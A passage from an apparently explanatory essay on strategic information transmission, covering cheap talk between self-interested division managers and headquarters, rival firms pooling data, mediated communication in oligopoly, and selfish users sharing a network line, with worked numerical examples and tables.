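In a simpler test, one program played a professor and the other a recruiter. A third of the students were strong. The recruiter gained a point for hiring a strong student and lost one for hiring a weak student, while the professor gained a point for any hire. The professor's best policy is to recommend every strong student and half the weak ones. The programs mostly settled on one of two policies. Under one, the professor recommended all the strong students and 45 percent of the weak ones. Under the other, it recommended none of the strong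 students and 55 percent of the weak ones, so students without a recommendation were more likely to be strong.

The two policies are equally informative, and nothing leads programs that start without a language toward the one in which a recommendation means praise. People's reasoning in the adviser game seems to start from telling the literal truth or believing it, but nothing leads these programs to start there. Language models learn from human writing and may well start where people do, so these results are a poor guide to how they would play.

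## A headquarters that relies on reports from self-interested divisions

The owner had one engineer to ask, but in a large company several people each know part of what matters, and each has his own department to look after. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) studied a company with two divisions whose decisions affect each other, where everyone communicates by cheap talk. They asked whether headquarters should make both decisions or leave them to the divisions.

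One of their examples is a multinational that saves money by selling similar products everywhere but loses sales where they don't suit local tastes. Suppose such a company makes refrigerators in a northern and a southern division. The size that suits customers in each region is equally likely to be anything from 200 to 400 litres, and tastes in the two regions are independent. Only each division's manager knows what its customers want.

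### Two dials

It helps to measure every size by its distance from the average of 300 litres, in hundreds of litres. If northern customers want *t*₁ and the two divisions build *d*₁ and *d*₂, the northern division's profit is a constant plus

$$\pi_1=-(d_1-t_1)^2-\delta\,(d_1-d_2)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from a poor fit with local tastes, and the second is the loss from building different models. The southern division's profit has the same form. *δ* measures how much the divisions need to coordinate. If *δ* is 10, a gap between the two models costs each division ten times as much as an equal gap between its model and local tastes.

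The other parameter, *λ*, is the weight a manager puts on his own division's profit, with the remaining 1 − *λ* on the other division's. He cares equally about both when *λ* is 1/2 and only about his own when it is 1. The chief executive wants the highest total profit. Alonso and colleagues take *λ* as given because a manager's pay and career usually depend mostly on his own division, and companies need such incentives to make managers work hard.

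The company can commit only to who decides. Under centralization, both managers report to the chief executive, who sets both sizes. Under decentralization, the managers send each other messages and then each sets his own size. Nobody can promise to use a message in a particular way. If the chief executive could, centralization would never be worse for the company, because she could promise to choose whatever the managers would have chosen.

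### Why managers exaggerate

Suppose each manager cares only about his own division and *δ* is 1. To maximise total profit, the chief executive moves each size 60 percent of the way towards its own region's taste and 40 percent towards the other's. If northern customers want 330 litres and she believes it, she builds 318 litres for the north and 312 for the south, assuming southern tastes are average.

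The northern manager would prefer 327 and 318 litres. He would get them if she believed that his customers wanted 345 litres. She keeps the northern size down partly so that southern customers don't get a refrigerator that is too big for them, and he doesn't care about those customers.

If his own customers want 300 litres, he has nothing to gain by exaggerating. He doesn't know what southern customers want, but on average they want 300 too, so he expects no conflict. If his customers want 302 litres, he would like her to believe 303, and if they want 380, he would like her to believe 420. He wants to exaggerate in proportion to how far his customers' tastes are from the average, because the compromise she imposes grows with that distance.

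Under decentralization, the northern manager wants to exaggerate even more. If the southern manager believes that northern customers want 330 litres, he expects the northern division to build 320 and moves halfway toward that size, to 310. If he believed they wanted 390, he would expect 360 and build 330. The northern manager could then also build 330, the size he wants, with no mismatch.

The amount by which a manager would like to exaggerate, divided by the distance of his customers' tastes from the average, can be called his exaggeration rate, *e*. Alonso and colleagues derive it for both arrangements:

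$$e_{\text{headquarters}}=\frac{(2\lambda-1)\,\delta}{\lambda+\delta},\qquad e_{\text{other division}}=\frac{(2\lambda-1)(\lambda+\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)+\delta}.$$

In the refrigerator example, the rate is 0.5 towards the chief executive and 2 towards the other manager.

### How much gets through

As with the engineer, nobody believes exact figures, and each manager can credibly reveal only an interval. Each interval is longer than the neighbouring one closer to the average, by four times the amount the manager would like to exaggerate at the boundary between them. For the engineer that amount was constant, so only a limited number of intervals fitted. Here it shrinks to zero towards the average of 300 litres, so infinitely many intervals fit, becoming narrower as they approach the average.

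When the northern manager reports to the chief executive, the boundaries above the average are at about 302, 307 and 327 litres, and more lie between the average and 302. He can therefore be very precise about tastes close to the average, but one message has to cover everything from 327 to 400. When he writes to the southern manager, one message covers everything from 310 to 400.

The share of the original variance in tastes that remains after such a report is

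$$S=\frac{e}{3+4e}.$$

This is 10 percent for reports to the chief executive and about 18 percent for messages to the other manager. It never exceeds 25 percent, because a manager can credibly say whether his customers want more or less than 300 litres, however much he wants to exaggerate. The engineer, by contrast, could convey nothing once his bias reached 1/4.

Unlike the engineer, who sometimes preferred an ignorant owner, a division manager never prefers a chief executive who knows nothing to one who knows the truth. He always wants her to believe a figure on the same side of the average as the truth but further out, so the truth is closer to that figure than the average is. He may still prefer her to know less than the whole truth. If his customers want 345 litres, he would like her to believe about 368. The message covering 327 to 400 leads her to expect 363, which suits him better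 than the truth. Before the managers learn local tastes, however, nobody in the company has a reason to want vaguer reports. Alonso and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals gives the highest expected total profit, and when the two regions are equally uncertain, each division expects half of it.

### Turning the dials

The table shows the share of variance that remains after each kind of message. It also shows the avoidable loss as a percentage of the combined variance of tastes in the two regions. The avoidable loss is the company's combined loss minus the loss a fully informed chief executive would incur. All the figures follow from the formulas of Alonso and colleagues.

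| Own-division weight *λ* | Need for coordination *δ* | Variance left, report to headquarters | Variance left, message to other division | Avoidable loss, headquarters decides | Avoidable loss, divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 8.9% | 0.79% | 0.30% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 2.14% | 1.96% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 2.57% | 2.57% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 23.4% | 2.32% | 1.48% |
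| 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 6.00% | 10.00% |
| 1 | 10 | 13.7% | 14.9% | 7.02% | 8.43% |

Managers communicate less under both arrangements when they are more selfish, but communication between the divisions worsens more. A higher *λ* makes the northern manager a more biased sender in either case. Under decentralization it also makes the southern manager, who receives his message, more biased in how he uses it, whereas the chief executive's aims don't change.

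A greater need for coordination makes the managers exaggerate more to the chief executive, because she builds more similar refrigerators and pays less attention to local tastes. The managers have less need to exaggerate to each other, because each is keener to match what the other will build and so responds more to the other's message. Reports to headquarters are still more informative than messages between the divisions whenever managers favour their own divisions, but the difference disappears as *δ* grows without limit.

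This complicates the idea that less information gets through when interests diverge. Managers can remain just as selfish while their reports get better or worse, because their incentive to exaggerate also depends on what the listener will do with the report.

### Who should decide

With *λ* and *δ* both equal to 1, a fully informed chief executive would still incur a combined loss of 0.4 times the combined variance, since one size can't suit both regions and two sizes don't match. Because the reports leave a tenth of the variance, her actual loss is

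$$0.4+0.6\times 0.1=0.46.$$

If the divisions decide, the loss is

$$\frac{4}{9}+\frac{11}{36}\times\frac{2}{11}=0.5.$$

The company would lose 4/9 if the managers knew each other's conditions exactly but made selfish choices, which is 0.044 more than the best possible loss. The vagueness of their messages adds another 0.056, so headquarters should decide in this case.

Alonso and colleagues prove that the divisions should decide whenever *λ* is below 17/28, or about 0.61, however great the need for coordination. When *λ* is 17/28, a manager values a dollar of his own division's profit about one and a half times as much as a dollar of the other's. The divisions should also decide whenever *δ* is below about 0.19, however selfish the managers are. Headquarters does better only when both selfishness and the need for coordination are large enough. If *δ* is 1, for example, headquarters does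 better when *λ* is above about 0.66.

When managers are only slightly selfish, it is better to leave decisions to the divisions, even when coordination matters most. Headquarters always coordinates the two decisions better, and the divisions always fit them better to local conditions. But when selfishness is slight, vague messages do far more harm than selfish choices, as with the single engineer, so the better arrangement is the one that vague messages harm less. They harm the divisions less because a manager already knows his own region and needs the other's message only to match sizes, while the chief executive depends on reports for everything she knows about local tastes.

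For managers who are only very slightly selfish, the formulas imply that the avoidable loss under decentralization is

$$\frac{4\delta}{1+4\delta}$$

times the avoidable loss under centralization. This fraction is always below one, which is why the divisions win at any level of *δ*. But it is 29 percent when *δ* is 0.1, 80 percent when it is 1 and 98 percent when it is 10. In the table, with *λ* at 0.6 and *δ* at 10, the divisions' advantage is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The theorem does refute the argument that important coordination always requires central control. In practice, though, a company with fairly unselfish managers and a very strong need for coordination could choose either arrangement and hardly notice the difference.

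The two divisions still have to talk, unlike the single engineer in Dessein's comparison, who had no need to report once he could decide for himself.

The order of decisions also matters. If the northern division builds first and the southern division can see what it built, the southern manager no longer has to guess. But the northern manager now follows his own customers' tastes more closely, because he knows the south will adjust. The duopolist whose rival could see its output behaved similarly. The southern manager, who sends his message before the north decides, then has more reason to exaggerate. With this timing, headquarters does better than the divisions at any *λ* above 1/2 once the need for coordination is large enough, although the divisions still do better at any given *δ* if their managers are unselfish enough.

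### Evidence from companies and laboratories

Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested these predictions, but they described two companies whose histories fit them. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the rest of the company performed. Alfred Sloan, who later ran it, left the divisions in charge but set up committees where they could exchange information, including one for engineers in 1923. The company also introduced a bonus plan that rewarded contributions to the profits of both the division and the whole corporation. Sloan wrote that the plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralization work.

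In the early 1990s, BP's oil and gas exploration division split itself into almost 50 largely independent units. At first, the units' leaders concentrated on their own results. The division then created groups where the leaders could share information, and began to reward and promote them for helping other units as well. Both companies combined a decentralized structure with incentives that made managers less partial to their own divisions, as the theory recommends. But each company changed its incentives and its channels of communication together, so we can't tell from these histories how much either change achieved.

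Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, tested the model in a laboratory. Participants communicated almost as well as the theory allows but used the information less well, so the theory predicted their messages better than their decisions. Those who played division managers put too much weight on making the two decisions match, and those who played headquarters put too little.

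*Centralized vs. Decentralized Management* reports a related experiment in which two divisions each needed a product and did best overall by having the same one. A central manager could learn which product was best only from the divisions, which had reasons to lie. Contrary to the theory, performance was higher when the central manager assigned the products. Unlike the refrigerator example, this game involves a choice between separate products, and both divisions know which one is best, so the result does not directly test the 17/28 threshold. But it suggests that a central decision maker can be useful in ways these models leave out.

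### When many people know about the same thing

In the refrigerator company, one manager's honesty doesn't affect the other's. Northern and southern tastes are unrelated, so an accurate report about the south doesn't change how much weight the chief executive gives to a report about the north. This is different when several people have evidence about the same fact.

Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013) analysed that case in *Strategic information transmission networks*. To apply their model to the warehouse, suppose the right size depends on the share *t* of customers who would use it, and is 10,000 square metres if all of them would. All values of *t* are equally likely. The owner has asked one randomly chosen customer, and each of her engineers has asked another. Each engineer again has a bias of 0.1, or 1,000 square metres.

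Suppose *k* engineers report honestly. The owner then has *k* + 1 answers, including her own. If *l* of them are "yes", her best estimate of the share is (*l* + 1)/(*k* + 3). Changing one report from "no" to "yes" therefore raises her estimate by 1/(*k* + 3).

With one engineer, a false "yes" adds 2,500 square metres to the expected size. The truth would leave that size 1,000 below what he wants, while the lie takes it 1,500 above, so he tells the truth. With two honest engineers, a lie adds 2,000, which leaves each just as far from his ideal as the truth does, so honesty is still possible. With three, a lie adds about 1,667 and overshoots by only 667, so each would lie.

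An engineer is willing to be honest only if

$$b\le\frac{1}{2(k+3)}.$$

However many engineers the owner hires, at most two can be honest if their bias is 0.1, and at most seven if it is 0.05. An engineer stays honest because a lie might move the decision too far. Each additional honest report reduces that risk by making his own less influential, even though his interests are no further from the owner's than before.

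With *k* honest reports, the owner's expected loss is 1/(6(*k* + 3)). It falls from 0.056 with no honest reports to 0.033 with two. If she had 20 engineers and they could all be honest, it would be about 0.007. Before they ask their customers, the engineers would also prefer that they all be honest, because their expected losses fall by the same amount as hers. The extra engineers don't harm her, but she has to ignore what they say. The limit assumes that each engineer either reports honestly or says the same thing whatever he has heard. Galeotti and colleagues found that, with more than two people, someone who can't be fully honest may sometimes convey a little information by choosing his message partly at random.

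The same problem affects opinion polls that people expect to influence policy. *Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) shows that everyone can answer honestly in equilibrium if the poll is small, but not if it is large. In a large poll, people with centrist views may answer truthfully while those with more extreme views do not. The policymaker can sometimes learn everything the respondents collectively know, but only by allowing for these strategic answers. A pollster who takes the answers at face value gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error.

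When several people make decisions, it also matters who receives the honest messages. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with five people whose biases are evenly spaced and fairly small. In one equilibrium, the other four report honestly to the person in the middle. In another, the person in the middle reports honestly to three of the others. Everyone prefers the second equilibrium in advance, although it has three honest messages instead of four. A first honest report improves a person's decision more than a fourth one does, and each person cares how well all five decide.

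### When another honest reporter helps

A sender may also find it easier to tell the truth when someone else is honest. In another example from Galeotti and colleagues, a sender must give the same message to two listeners, one whose action is lower than she wants and one whose action is higher. A lie that lowers both actions improves the high one and worsens the low one. If the listener who acts too high is further from her ideal, she may be tempted to lie. But if he also hears from another honest source, her message affects him less, so she gains less by lying. In this example, the largest bias he can have without her lying rises from 1.25 to about 1.51.

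For similar reasons, open meetings sometimes work better than private conversations. Suppose a company has two groups of equal size, and people agree within each group but not across groups. If the disagreement is moderate, public messages are better, because anyone who lied to the other group would also mislead their own. If it is large, people stop being honest in public, and private messages are better because members of each group can still inform one another.

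Another exception can arise when decisions draw on the same facts. In *Essays on Strategic Communication* (2020), Habermacher considered an adviser who reports facts that each affect two products, and who agrees with the decision maker about only one of them. If someone else reports honestly on the facts that matter most for the second product, the adviser's reports have less influence on that decision. He then has less to gain by distorting them, so the decision maker can trust him more about the first product.

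Headquarters can also make a manager more trustworthy by limiting what he learns, as the owner did when she ordered a coarse survey. In Habermacher (2022), *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence*, each manager may learn about two features that affect the design of two products. If he knows about both and they point in opposite directions for one product, he can gain by misreporting whichever feature counts against the design he wants. A manager who knows about only one feature has fewer ways to gain by lying. Headquarters therefore does better if a manager never learns what he would not report truthfully.

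## Rival firms deciding in advance whether to pool their data

The refrigerator company's chief executive cared about total profit, but competing firms have no common boss who does. Each firm usually earns more when the other sells less, so if opposed interests made people prefer to exchange less information, the effect should be clearest between rivals. Economists have studied this case since the early 1980s. In most of their models, the firms decide whether to share before any of them has learned anything, and whatever they then share is true. Credibility is therefore not an issue at first, and the only question is whether a firm would choose in advance to keep a rival less informed.

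### How rivals respond to each other

In the earlier duopoly, the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that expects its rival to make *q* units earns the most by making (12 − *q*)/2, so it makes half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from the rival. Economists call actions like these strategic substitutes, because each party's best reply when others do more is to do less. If the best reply is to do more, the actions are strategic complements. Prices are usually complements when firms sell similar things. If one hotel raises its price, the hotel next door can charge more without losing as many guests.

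### Two secrets

Suppose one firm learns something its rival doesn't know, and both then choose their output at the same time. In the first example, the firm learns market demand. The price is equally likely to be 15 minus total output or 9 minus total output, and production still costs nothing. In the second example, the firm learns its own cost, which is equally likely to be 0 or 6 per unit. The rival's cost is 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus total output.

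| What the firm learns | Rival's output if secret | Rival's output if shared | Firm's profit if secret | Firm's profit if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is high | 4 | 5 | 30.25 | 25 |
| Demand is low | 4 | 3 | 6.25 | 9 |
| Its cost is low | 4 | 3 | 30.25 | 36 |
| Its cost is high | 4 | 5 | 6.25 | 4 |

If the informed firm keeps its secret, it expects a profit of 18.25 in both examples. Sharing lowers this to 17 if the secret is demand and raises it to 20 if the secret is cost. A rival that learns demand is high produces more, just when the informed firm has the most to sell, but one that learns the informed firm's cost is low expects it to produce a lot and so produces less itself.

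The same calculation works for any uncertain number with variance *s*², which is 9 here. When a firm chooses its best output, its margin per unit equals that output, so its profit is its output squared. Its expected profit is then the square of its average output plus the variance of its output. The average is 4 whether or not the firms share, so sharing changes expected profit only by changing the variance.

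If the firm keeps its information secret, its output moves by half of any change in demand or cost, which adds *s*²/4 to its expected profit. The rival's output doesn't move, and the rival gains nothing. If the firm shares news about demand, both outputs move by a third of the change, and each firm gains *s*²/9. If it shares news about its cost, its own output moves by two-thirds of the change and the rival's by one-third in the other direction, so the firm gains 4*s*²/9 and the rival *s*²/9. Sharing lowers the joint gain from *s*²/4 to 2*s*²/9 in the demand example and raises it to 5*s*²/9 in the cost example.

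Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, proved for uncertain demand that pooling raises expected profit exactly when it makes each firm's output vary more. She noted that output may vary less even though the pooled data are more informative for every firm in Blackwell's sense. A lone firm with better data would always adjust its output more, but rivals that pool their data adjust in the same direction, which moves the price against both.

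The firms' customers would prefer sharing in the demand example. Their expected gain from paying less than they would be willing to is half the square of total output, and the part due to uncertainty rises from *s*²/8 to 2*s*²/9. This increase is larger than the firms' combined loss. Clarke (1983) found the same conflict in a market with many firms. The firms never all want to share unless they can also cooperate on strategy afterwards, but society does best if they share and still compete.

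### When firms set prices

The firms' interests are equally opposed in both output examples. Each wants the other to make less, and the secret is worth *s*²/4 to its owner either way. Whether a firm wants to share therefore depends on what the information is about and how the rival responds to it, as well as on how far their interests diverge.

The answer changes again if the firms respond differently. Suppose each sets a price and sells 6 units minus its own price plus half the rival's price. Without uncertainty, each charges 4. The table gives the gains from uncertainty as multiples of *s*².

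| Firms choose | The secret | Informed firm, if secret | Informed firm, if shared | Rival, if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Market demand | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Output | Its own cost | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Price | Market demand | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Price | Its own cost | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.018 |
| Price | Demand for its own product | 0.250 | 0.284 | 0.018 |

A firm that sets prices gains by announcing strong market demand because its rival then charges more. The firm would rather hide its own cost. The rival charges more if it learns that the firm's cost is high. This sends customers to the firm, but the firm earns little on each of them. The rival charges less if it learns that the cost is low, which is when extra customers are worth the most to the firm.

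*Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) proved the results for market demand. If the two goods are substitutes, secrecy is a dominant strategy (best whatever the rival does) for firms that choose output, and sharing is dominant for firms that set prices. Both results reverse if the goods are complements, such as printers and ink. For complements, outputs are strategic complements and prices are strategic substitutes, so across the four cases firms share information about common demand when their actions are strategic complements.

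Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that when demand is uncertain and firms choose output, the only equilibrium is not to share, however closely their private signals are related. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that private costs reverse the incentives to share under both output and price competition. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, likewise found that firms choosing output share firm-specific information but not information about a common uncertainty.

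By the 1990s these results looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all of them, and Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, summarise the two main effects of sharing in that model. Helping rivals understand their own profits benefits a firm if actions are strategic complements and harms it if they are substitutes. Helping rivals understand the firm's profits benefits the firm. Sharing news about market demand has both effects, and for firms that choose output, the harm from the first outweighs the benefit from the second. Sharing news about a firm's own cost has only the second effect if firms' costs are unrelated. The profit formula that Currarini and Feri use doesn't cover firms that set prices and have private costs, so the second effect doesn't explain why those firms prefer secrecy.

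### Agreements to pool

A firm may be unwilling to give its data away but willing to exchange it for a rival's. Suppose the firms choose output under uncertain demand, and their products differ enough that a unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price only half as much as a unit of its own. Secrecy still gives the informed firm 0.25*s*², while sharing gives each firm 0.16*s*². If each firm is equally likely to be the one that learns about demand, promising to disclose its findings lowers a firm's expected profit by 0.045*s*², while receiving the other's findings raises it by 0.08*s*².

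Each firm does best by receiving its rival's data and withholding its own, so without an agreement neither discloses, though both would gain 0.035*s*² if both did. Vives had noticed that pooling can raise both firms' profits without being self-enforcing. Kirby proposed an association that gives pooled data only to members who contribute. Of the 64 American trade associations she surveyed, 24 ran an information exchange, and eight of those restricted the results to participants.

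Whether such an exchange is profitable then depends on how closely the products compete. Let *μ* be the effect of a rival's output on a firm's price, relative to the effect of the firm's own output. In the example, pooling raises joint profit if 2/(2 + *μ*)² is more than 1/4, which requires *μ* to be below about 0.83. If both firms receive imperfect data about demand, as in Raith's model, they always gain from pooling when *μ* is below 2/3 and never when it is above 0.83. Between those values, the result depends on how accurate the data are. In this case, less opposed interests favour sharing. Kirby found that steeply rising production costs also favour sharing, because they make firms respond less strongly to what they learn.

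If the products are identical (*μ* = 1), two firms with uncertain demand won't pool their data, even reciprocally. Blurring the data doesn't help, because if the rival learns only part of the variation in demand, the informed firm's loss and the rival's gain shrink in the same proportion, and the loss is still larger. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, prove this more generally for a platform that adds random noise to the reports of two similar firms. Noise can make them join only if the platform also offers its own data, which a firm gets without relying on its rival.

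Membership can be harder to refuse when there are more firms. Suppose three firms sell identical products, and each has a noisy estimate of demand, with 90 percent of its variation reflecting real changes in demand. Under Kirby's formulas, each firm gains 0.0623*s*² if there is no pool and 0.0603*s*² if all three join. But a firm that leaves while the others continue gains only 0.0596*s*², so it stays, even though all three would be better off without the pool. Li proved that complete pooling is less profitable than no pooling for any number of such firms, although the difference disappears as their total information grows.

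A firm's willingness to join therefore doesn't show that the pool makes it better off. There is also an equilibrium in which no firm joins, and the firms would choose it if they could coordinate.

Before a market shock, firms may not know which of them will learn of it. Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour (2026), in *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors*, study a platform that firms can join only at that stage. They find that when two firms have equal costs, the one more likely to detect the shock is more reluctant to join. In the example with different products, if exactly one of the two firms will be informed, a firm expects to gain 0.16*s*² if they pool their data, and 0.25*s*² times its chance of being informed if they don't. It refuses to pool if that chance is above 64 percent, because it would usually be giving information rather than receiving it.

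In Çelik and colleagues' model, if the firms are equally likely to detect the shock, the one with higher production costs is more reluctant to pool its data because it relies on uncertainty to restrain a more efficient competitor. In larger markets, though, it may join once several competitors have, to avoid being the only one without the data.

### Wanting to share and being believed

In the cost example, a firm that chooses output would agree in advance to reveal its cost, because that raises its expected profit from 18.25 to 20. Suppose it then learns that its cost is 6. If it reports this honestly, it earns a profit of 4, compared with 6.25 if the rival had learned nothing. If the rival believed a false claim that the cost was 0, the rival would produce only 3 units, and the firm's profit would be 9. So at the interim stage the firm wants to lie, even though it wanted an honest exchange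 before it knew its cost.

Kirby's model, like most others, assumes that members report truthfully. She suggests that firms might be able to check reports, or that a single member can't distort an aggregate enough to make lying worthwhile. If firms can prove their costs, those with low costs will, so a rival can infer that a silent firm has high costs. Currarini and Feri note that the rival may learn less from silence if it isn't sure that the firm knows its own cost.

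A firm's costs are often hard to prove because they come from internal accounts that outsiders don't audit. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proved that firms able to send misleading information will always do so, and proposed a costly way of making their reports credible. Whatever its own cost, such a firm wants its rival to produce as little as possible, just as an engineer might want the largest possible warehouse regardless of demand.

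A mediator can sometimes help, as with one adviser. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example in which the price is 3 minus total output and each firm's cost is either 0 or 2. Neither firm can produce more than 0.9 units, and each has a low cost with probability 0.8. If the firms announce their costs to each other, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.024 if it is honest and 0.047 if it claims a low cost, provided the other firm is honest and believes the announcement.

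Now the firms report privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs, so what a firm learns depends on what it reports. A high-cost firm that lies still makes its rival produce less, but it never hears the announcement and so doesn't know how much the rival will make. Its expected profit from lying falls to 0.018, so it tells the truth. A low-cost firm produces 0.9 units in any case and has no use for the information.

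In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) work out when this method can succeed if actions are strategic complements. Each firm has private information unrelated to the others', reports to the mediator, and receives a recommendation. In their pricing example, every firm wants its rivals to charge more. Rivals do charge more when a firm's report suggests it will set a high price, so firms are tempted to send such reports. The mediator has to offset this temptation by giving more information to firms whose reports suggest a low price.

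Dai and Merotto prove that when firms' private information is about their own costs, no mediator can convey any of it, whatever the distribution of costs. A low-cost firm charges less but earns more on each extra sale, so it gains the most from higher rival prices. Any information valuable enough to make it admit a low cost, and so face lower rival prices, would also tempt high-cost firms to claim a low cost, because lower rival prices hurt them less.

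If the secret is demand for a firm's own product, a firm with weak demand both charges less and gains less from higher rival prices. Better information may be enough to keep it honest without attracting firms with strong demand, but only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. With two firms, no production costs, and a rival's price affecting sales half as much as a firm's own, Dai and Merotto's condition requires it to be less than a fifth of the average. Deciding in advance, the two firms would want to share their data even if the weakest possible demand were higher than that. By the calculation behind the table of gains, full sharing would raise each firm's gain from uncertainty from 0.25*s*² to about 0.30*s*², counting both what the firm reveals and what it learns.

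In Dai and Merotto's model of product quality, each extra unit of quality raises a firm's demand by *w* and its cost by 1 − *w*. With the same two firms, some form of sharing can raise their expected joint profit whenever *w* is above 1/11, but once the firms know their quality, a mediator can get information from them only if *w* is at least 1/3. At *w* = 0.2, for example, full sharing would increase each firm's gain from uncertainty by 28 percent. The obstacle is the same as with private costs, because higher quality raises a firm's cost by more than its price, so a firm with a better product gains less from a rival's higher price.

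The two firms could still share information if they committed to it before learning their quality, for instance by giving the mediator direct access to their records. In Dai and Merotto's model, this yields the highest joint profit possible with the firms' information. A mediator who must rely on the firms' reports achieves strictly less whenever sharing can raise joint profit.

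## A network manager whose selfish users know less about each other

Rival firms judge a data pool by its effect on their own profits. Canzian and colleagues instead make their comparison from the point of view of a network manager who neither receives data nor passes it on. She runs a line that several users share and wants all of them served well, but each user sends as much as suits him. In another part of the paper, she collects reports and punishes users who send too much, but she does neither in the comparison that the paper explains by citing Holmström and Crawford and Sobel.

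### The shared line

The line carries 5 megabits per second. Packets of data arrive at random moments and queue for a single server, and in a queue of this kind the average delay is one divided by the spare capacity, which is whatever the total traffic leaves unused. A user of type *t* who sends at rate *d* gets

$$d^{\,t}\times(5-\text{total traffic}).$$

A user's payoff is his rate, raised to the power *t*, divided by the average delay. A high-type user, who might be moving large files that can wait, has *t* = 1, so he values 1 percent more speed as much as 1 percent more spare capacity. A low-type user, such as someone on a call, might have less use for extra speed. He has *t* = 0.1, so the same gain in speed is worth only a tenth as much to him. Each user is equally likely to be of either type, regardless of the other users' types.

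The manager's payoff is the geometric mean of the users' payoffs. With four users, she multiplies the four payoffs and takes the fourth root. This favors payoffs that are both high and evenly distributed, because her payoff is zero if any user gets nothing. If traffic exceeds capacity, the queue grows without limit and her payoff is zero.

### Three sets of rates

Suppose first that every user knows every other user's type, which game theorists call complete information. A user who raises his rate slightly gains in proportion to *t*/*d* and loses in proportion to 1/*S*, where *S* is the spare capacity. He stops where the two are equal, at *d* = *tS*. If *T* is the sum of all the types, total traffic is *TS*, and since traffic and spare capacity add up to 5,

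$$S=\frac{5}{1+T},\qquad d=\frac{5t}{1+T}.$$

Compliant users would send what the manager wants. In her geometric mean of *n* payoffs, one user's speed counts for only 1/*n*, while the spare capacity he uses up is a loss to all *n*. The best rate is therefore *tS*/*n*, which gives

$$d=\frac{5t}{n+T}.$$

In *Linearly Coupled Communication Games*, Su and van der Schaar (2009) derived both formulas for a wider class of games in which each user's payoff falls linearly as the others do more.

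Now suppose that each user knows only his own type and the odds for the rest. He can't respond to the actual spare capacity, so he responds to what he expects. Let *R* be the room he expects the others to leave him, before he sends anything himself. His best rate is *t*(*R* − *d*), or

$$d=\frac{t}{1+t}\,R.$$

A high type takes half the room and a low type takes one eleventh. On average a user takes 13/44 of it, so the room that the other *n* − 1 users leave is

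$$R=\frac{5}{1+\frac{13}{44}(n-1)}.$$

With four users, *R* is about 2.65. A high type sends 1.33 and a low type sends 0.24, whatever the other users need.

An informed user follows the same rule but responds to the actual room. If the others send one more unit, an informed high type sends half a unit less, so the users' rates are strategic substitutes, like the outputs of the rival firms.

### When the manager gains

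These are the manager's average payoffs, calculated from the formulas of Canzian and colleagues.

| Users | Compliant | Selfish, informed | Selfish, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.430 | 2.423 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

As the paper reports, the ranking changes between three and four users. The difference is only about 3 percent at four users but grows to about 17 percent at eight. In both cases, selfishness hurts the manager far more than the choice between informed and uninformed users does.

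The averages hide a lot. With four users, the outcome depends on how many of them are high types.

| High types among four | Chance | Traffic, informed | Traffic, uninformed | Manager, compliant | Manager, informed | Manager, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 3.66 | 3.22 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.12 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 3.44 | 3.13 | 2.55 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
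| 3 | 4/16 | 3.78 | 4.22 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4.00 | 5.30 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0 |

When few users need much, as in the 11 cases out of 16 with at most two high types, informed users see that the line is nearly empty and send more to fill it. A single high type among three low types sends 2.17 if he knows their types and 1.33 if he doesn't. His ignorance helps the manager, who would like him to send only 0.94.

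When many users need a lot, informed users send less, but uninformed users don't adjust. If all four users are high types, each sends 1.00 if informed and 1.33 if uninformed, and in the uninformed case the total is more than the line can carry.

A high type who knows he is the only one sends 0.84 more than he would if uninformed, while one who knows that all the others are high types sends only 0.33 less. This is roughly why uninformed users leave more capacity unused on average. With four users they leave 1.87, against 1.72 for informed users. With eight they leave 1.15 against 0.99, a larger gap in proportion.

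Uninformed users always send more than the manager would like. Knowing less only makes them less able to take advantage of an empty line, and it sometimes leads them to overload the line. The risk of overload is 1 in 16 with four users and about 1 in 7 with eight. Canzian and colleagues' plots of average delay under incomplete information stop at three users for a high type and at five for a low type, because with more users that type faces some chance of an endless queue. A manager who cared only about average delay would therefore want informed users once there were four, which is when the manager in the paper starts to prefer uninformed ones.

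### What the users would want

The two types of user disagree. These are their average payoffs by the same formulas.

| Users | Type | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | 2.19 | 1.76 |
| 4 | Low | 1.71 | 2.09 |
| 4 | Average of the two | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| 8 | High | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 8 | Low | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| 8 | Average of the two | 0.86 | 0.94 |

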